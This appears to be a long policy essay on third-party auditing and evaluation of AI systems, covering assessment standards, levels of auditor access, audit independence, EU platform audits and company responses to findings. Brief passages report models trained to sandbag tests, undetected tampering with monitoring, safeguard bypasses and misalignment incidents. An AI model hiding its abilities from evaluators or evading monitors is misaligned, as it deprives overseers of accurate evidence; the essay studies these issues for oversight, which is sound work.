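| Model | Elicitation, statistics, and the subject of the test, such as biology | Queries to show that an ability exists, and usually more to argue that it doesn't | A new version, or better methods of using the old one | A score with its margin of error and the test conditions |
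| Individual decision | Law, and knowledge of the job | What the tool received and produced, its version, and what people did with the result | Nothing, though new evidence can reopen the case | Reasons written for the person, and any remedy |
| Incident | Forensics, engineering and interviewing | Logs, change records and the people involved | Nothing, though new evidence can change the account | An account of causes, with changes to make |

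A verdict on a decision or an incident concerns a past event, so it doesn't expire. If the employer wrongly rejected someone in March, a better version of the tool in June doesn't make the rejection right.

Few people have all the skills in any one row. The British technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills among the main challenges for the country's assurance market. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

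Some advice on reports applies to every object. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a report should list what the auditor left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

### Standards for assessors

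International standards also set rules for assessors. The page *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* from Cofrac, the French accreditation body, shows which standard applies to which kind of work. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Standard | Who follows it | What they do | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit an organisation's system and certify it | A certificate for the vendor's AI management system |
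| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluate a product against requirements and certify it | A certificate for one version of the tool |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure something by a validated method | The share of CVs that the tool misreads |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine an object, often using professional judgement | Whether recruiters at one employer can really open hidden applications |
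| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Check a claim that someone has made | Whether the scores agree with recruiters nine times out of ten, as advertised |

Under ISO/IEC 17029, verification checks whether a claim, usually about something that has already happened, is true, while validation checks whether a claim about an intended use is plausible. A developer's argument that its next model will be safe to release is closer to a validation claim.

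CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third parties that assess high-risk AI under the AI Act. This makes sense because the Act's requirements apply to products. A product certifier can still use a laboratory's measurements and an audit of the manufacturer as evidence.

A national accreditation body accredits a certifier or laboratory after examining whether it meets the relevant standard for a particular activity, and repeats the examination regularly. Accreditation bodies themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011 and recognise each other's work through international agreements, so a customer in Portugal can rely on a Danish certifier without investigating it. Accreditation covers only the named activity, and although it is evidence that the assessor is competent, it does not show that any particular product is good.

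### Why laboratory rules fit model testing poorly

ISO/IEC 17025 fits model testers' work less well than the other standards fit other assessors' work, although it seems the obvious choice because model testers measure things. According to the *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* page from IAS, another accreditation body, the standard's requirements cover method validation, metrological traceability (linking measurements to recognised references) and, where applicable, measurement uncertainty.

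Nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of ability to help build a weapon, so evaluators can't check their tests the way a water laboratory checks its instrument, by measuring a sample with a known amount of lead. AISI's sandbagging exercise came fairly close by using models trained to hide their abilities, but the testers couldn't reliably identify them. A water laboratory would have to stop using an instrument that failed a check like that.

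CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The results also depend on who does the testing. Two competent laboratories testing the same sample for lead should find the same amount, but a team that is better at eliciting a model's capabilities will get a higher score from the same model. A laboratory that keeps using the method it validated last year may also miss what attackers have learned since.

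The standard could still help model testers with routine tasks such as keeping records and controlling versions. It also suits simpler product tests. For example, a laboratory can measure how many CVs the hiring tool misreads by having people transcribe a thousand CVs and comparing their transcripts with the tool's output.

### Queries, internal information, weights and records

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

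- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was.
- **White-box access** covers the weights and internal calculations, and lets the auditor train the model further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers facts about how the company built and uses the system, such as source code, training data and the results of its own tests.

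A company can give an auditor the weights alone or the records alone, so outside-the-box access isn't simply a step above white-box access.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Queries can therefore reveal faults but can't guarantee that there are none. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether this brings back a dangerous ability that the developer's safety training had suppressed.

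Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect answers and look for a pattern. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal state would be stronger evidence that the chatbot wasn't adjusting its answers to match. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal state are imperfect.

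Records help auditors decide what to test. For example, if they show that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, auditors know which biases to look for first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, are easy to repeat, and work whatever is inside the model. An auditor who read all the vendor's documents but never ran the hiring tool would know only what the vendor meant to build. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues', because query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

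How much access an assessor needs also depends on the question. A thousand queries can give a good estimate of how often the tool misreads two-column CVs, but someone reviewing a single past rejection also needs the records of that decision.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Each level specifies how much access and time auditors get. The costs given for the levels are rough estimates.

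| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with some filters switched off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, and interviews | Sloppy practice, and test results chosen because they look good | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
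| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

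The level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. AVERI and its co-authors recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment, and level 4 by late 2027.

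The scheme's main advantage is that auditors must state what they took on trust. At level 1, an auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. PIP's certifier would have needed to drop the assumption that nobody was lying to discover the unapproved gel.

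### The developers' case for limits

Developers' strongest objection to deep access is security, because anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Trade secrets are also a real concern, since the same auditors may work for several competitors, and at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

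Developers can also argue that outside assessors don't always need much access. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes some assessors as providing extra capacity for specialised tests. A biologist hired to run one such test has no obvious need to see board minutes.

These are good reasons not to hand out copies of the weights, but much weaker reasons to refuse access altogether. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own programs on a model without being able to copy it. The auditors could first develop the programs on a mock version of the model. Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts with penalties for leaks already protect secrets in financial audits. The developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because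 competitors regularly try to hire them.

No interface is perfectly safe, because some combinations of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. So developers need a way to object to particular requests, and a third party to settle the dispute. Some jurisdictions already define part of this access by law. Illinois auditors will be entitled to unredacted versions of published documents, and the European Commission can request the same access that a provider's employees have.

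In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks frontier companies to give embedded evaluators, who work temporarily inside a company, the same access as highly privileged employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

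OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

### How long a result lasts

How often to repeat an assessment depends on how fast the object changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests examining things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each prompt a review, and automated monitoring would cover a product's daily behaviour. Each result would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count as material.

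Suppose the hiring-tool vendor changes its tool ten times a year, and each change independently has a 5% chance of affecting the error rate enough to matter. The chance that none of the ten does so is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Testing the tool every six months instead would raise this to about 77% by the end of each period. Running a thousand stored CVs through the tool after every change would be better still, and costs little. The vendor's complaints procedure can probably wait for the annual audit.

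### The Gujarat experiment

Companies normally choose and pay their own certifiers and notified bodies, and in Illinois they will also choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Before the experiment, the rules already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant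 cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
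- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, and 29% of them falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the improvement, rather than the choice of more honest auditors.

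Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. In 2015, Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state, with factories paying a fixed amount.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project, gives preliminary results for factories where inspections had doubled from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. More frequent audits of AI companies may achieve little for the same reason.

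The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. The repeat measurements worked because pollution is a physical quantity. Someone could check an auditor of the hiring tool in the same way, by rerunning a sample of the CVs. An opinion about whether a developer takes safety seriously would be much harder to check, because two honest auditors might disagree.

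### The 2026 proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that Congress therefore needs to ensure the government can still oversee private assessors.

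Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. The proposal addresses this weakness, but its fee structure is opt-in, and the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to join. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, roughly 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, sometimes because they said they were exempt.

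It would also be harder to assign AI auditors at random than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could all measure the same pollutants. A specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in computer security, so a clearinghouse would have to match skills before choosing at random, and might find only two or three qualified candidates.

CDT is more cautious about choosing a single design. It has set out eight factors that effective third-party assessment requires, and *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. One of its examples is New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Neutral assignment wouldn't have solved that problem, because even a fully independent auditor would have calculated the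 same selection rates.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from the leading companies' promises to give evaluators access, and asks how to make the results useful. An evaluator could have the same access as an employee and a copy of every document, but still lack a test that could prove the company wrong. As one remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that evaluators write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results.

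None of these changes would remove every conflict of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for missing recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Of the problems Bak-Coleman raises, the hardest to fix is that an evaluator who publishes an unflattering report may not be given access again. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't help, since they still need the company to let them in. A clearinghouse could remove this pressure only if companies had to admit the auditors it sent.

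## Do evaluations change what companies do?

Evaluations sometimes change what AI companies do, but there are few clear public examples. Researchers at Harvard looked for companies' responses to outside findings about significant risks in frontier models, and found adequate responses to about one in seven. Companies respond more visibly when laws attach consequences to a result, though a company may still ignore its auditor until a regulator intervenes.

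### What happened to 179 findings

Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into distinct findings and narrowed these down:

| Step | What the researchers counted | Findings |
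|---|---|---|
| All findings | Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Significant risks | Findings that met criteria set in advance | 179 |
| No adequate response | Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

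The researchers used the developers' own frameworks to define hazards, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as trivial. But harms outside those frameworks, such as biased scoring of job applicants, probably weren't counted.

A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose an institute reports that a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus if the user claims to make vaccines. If the developer announced a new filter and credited the institute, that would count. A promise to keep improving safety would not count, nor would the same filter if the developer didn't mention the institute.

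The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a visible response, which may be larger than the share that companies ignored. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid showing attackers its weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, so it is hard to connect a change to a finding. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the most recent findings. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the other 77 would still make up 43% of the significant-risk findings.

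The count leaves out unpublished findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses, which encourage developers to let assessors in but allow the developers to keep adverse findings from the public. Readers then learn only that a review took place. We can't tell whether companies act on these findings more or less often than on published ones.

Given these limits, Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to such risks in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. An unannounced fix may protect people just as well as an announced one, but a government can't count it as evidence when deciding whether to rely on voluntary testing.

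Companies' responses to AI incidents are hard to find too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 163 reports tagged in an incident database as official responses from developers or deployers. It found that 97% were not official responses but other material, such as reactions from other people or quotes that journalists had obtained. The companies quoted often blamed a third party or the user.

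Policymakers did slightly better than companies. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case. The researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

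*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out what a duty to respond might involve. A company would document what it did about a finding and why, and send this to the assessor and to the public body that oversees the assessor. The assessor would then retest the system, partly to check that the correction hadn't broken something else.

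### The platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already contains part of such a system. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that the DSA covers online platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and commission independent audits. If an auditor isn't fully satisfied, the company must publish a report on what it did about the auditor's recommendations and why it rejected any of them. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, so these duties now apply to a major AI product.

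KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms covered, but its figures come from published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| No overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
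| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms get a negative overall opinion although they meet most of their obligations, because failing a single one is normally enough.

The fall in negative opinions on individual obligations is some evidence that platforms correct the problems auditors find. For example, negative opinions on recommender systems, which choose what users see, disappeared in 2025. But negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found little evidence that short-term corrections in this area last. Four platforms were new to the 2025 round, so part of the change may come from comparing different companies.

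### What the auditors left out

In the first round of Digital Services Act (DSA) audits, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on these duties for about one in six platforms.

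The Commission was already investigating the four platforms. An industry group of large accounting firms had advised auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert thinks the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that nothing in the DSA explicitly allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation. At Facebook, the accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions although it reported that the company had cooperated fully. So the audits gave the least information where the regulator already suspected a problem.

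When auditors did give opinions, they often relied on the platform's own criteria. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that EY would not interpret the law, and instead cited Meta's definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" decision. Several auditors declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. If ChatGPT's auditor does the same, the audit will contain very little about the model.

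### What followed the audits

X, formerly Twitter, had a tougher first auditor, FTI Consulting, which gave negative opinions on the company's risk management despite an open investigation. FTI found, for instance, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. The opinions BDO did give on individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments.

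Pornhub has kept FTI as its auditor but has not followed its advice. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across the whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults.

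Regulators took longer but could do more. By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine on X for breaching transparency rules. In July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million and gave it until 20 October to submit a plan for assessing and reducing its systemic risks properly (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

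These were the same duties on which AliExpress's auditor had given no opinion in the first round. According to Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, the Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated illegal offers by relying on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation. An auditor could have noticed this without secret evidence.

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared, and it bases its decisions on its own findings, so the audits should not be credited with the fines.

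### What a bad result costs

The consequence of a bad result depends heavily on the object:

| Object | Usual consequence of a bad result | Who decides | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation: its management system | Loss of the certificate | The certifier | The company can keep selling its products |
| Product: a high-risk AI system in the EU | Correction, withdrawal or a fine | A market surveillance authority | The provider's other products |
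| Model | A delayed release or new safeguards | Usually the developer | Use inside the company, and copies already downloaded |
| Individual decision | Reversal, reconsideration or compensation | The organisation, an authority or a court | Decisions about everyone else |
| Large platform under the DSA | A published reply, and possibly an order or a fine of up to 6% of turnover | The platform, then the Commission | The service, until the Commission acts |

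A certifier can withdraw the hiring-tool vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fairly quickly, because the vendor agreed to the certifier's rules. The vendor might then lose a large customer that insists on certification, but the tool stays on the market. Withdrawing the tool itself would protect every future applicant, but the authority needs legal powers and good evidence to do that. A court needs evidence about only one applicant to order the employer to reconsider a rejection, but the order may help nobody else.

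### Why nobody may have to act on a finding about a model

Once the EU's rules for hiring tools apply, an assessor who finds that a tool keeps no logs will have found a breach, which the provider will have to correct. But if a tester finds that a model can write a working cyberattack, nobody has necessarily broken a rule, because most laws don't limit models' abilities. Someone has to decide how dangerous the ability is and what to do about it.

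The developer usually decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as industry practice, with outside assessments supplementing the developer's own work. Government testers mostly advise, and Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a developer to change a model. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are.

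Responsibility is even less clear when several companies build on one another's work. Suppose a university finds that a language model scores CVs lower when they mention a disability. The developer can reply that the vendor of a hiring tool chose to use the model for that purpose. The vendor can't retrain the model and may never read the report, and the employer may not know which model the tool uses. A rejected applicant could sue the employer but probably hasn't heard of the finding either. It would help to send each company the findings relevant to its own system, without other companies' trade secrets, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes.

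Sometimes nobody can fully act on an evaluation, even if they want to. After the American tests of GLM-5.2, Z.ai could add safeguards to its next model, but it couldn't change the copies that people had already downloaded.

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour goes further, arguing that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof by letting companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. Alfour objects to this especially when evaluators themselves say they can't establish that a system is safe. But developers can't establish that either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Requiring developers to prove safety now might amount to banning the most advanced models. Some supporters of such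 a rule would welcome a ban, but that is a much bigger decision than how to run an evaluation.

### Does voluntary evaluation work without the law?

Supporters of voluntary evaluation argue that companies have their own reasons to respond. They want to protect their reputations and win contracts, and fixing a fault is cheaper before release than after. A company that expects a fine for every bad result may also show assessors less. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside tests as additional evidence for a developer's claims about capabilities and safeguards.

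Some documented evidence suggests that evaluations change what companies do. Anthropic prepared changes to its February 2026 risk report after METR criticised it, without a legal order requiring it to. In the Belfer study, 25 of the significant-risk findings received an adequate public response. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety in 2026, although they did so after misalignment incidents rather than because of an evaluation.

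Reputation can also give companies a reason to report less, since customers can't punish a company for results they never see. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in the areas where bad findings could harm their reputation or attract regulators.

Procurement could put more pressure on companies, because a large buyer can demand evaluation results before it signs. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits and requirements for government procurement. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that these depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. A government buyer also needs an evaluation it trusts and a pass mark, and neither is settled for frontier models.

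The best-documented case of a legal requirement for evaluation affecting a product is TikTok Lite Rewards. The DSA requires platforms to assess the risks of an important new feature before launching it. TikTok launched the programme without this assessment and ended up withdrawing it from the EU, as Albert recounts. There is also some evidence from frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

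But a legal duty to commission an audit is not enough to change what companies do. X and Pornhub had compulsory audits and rejected the advice, and many New York employers published no audit of their hiring tools under Local Law 144. A government can also act forcefully on poor evidence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper in favour of compulsory vetting, criticises a US government order about Anthropic's Fable model. The order followed a tip rather than a systematic evaluation. Another company had told the government that it had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently.

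Voluntary evaluation therefore looks most useful for faults that a company is willing to correct. It is much less reliable when the remedy would make the company lose many users or delay its work by months, and in those cases a regulator needs the power to require it. Even then, requiring companies to reply publicly to each serious finding would be a fairly undemanding first step, because they could still disagree if they gave reasons.

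Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine its members or expel them from the industry. An AI body without similar powers would leave developers free to release a model that had failed its tests.
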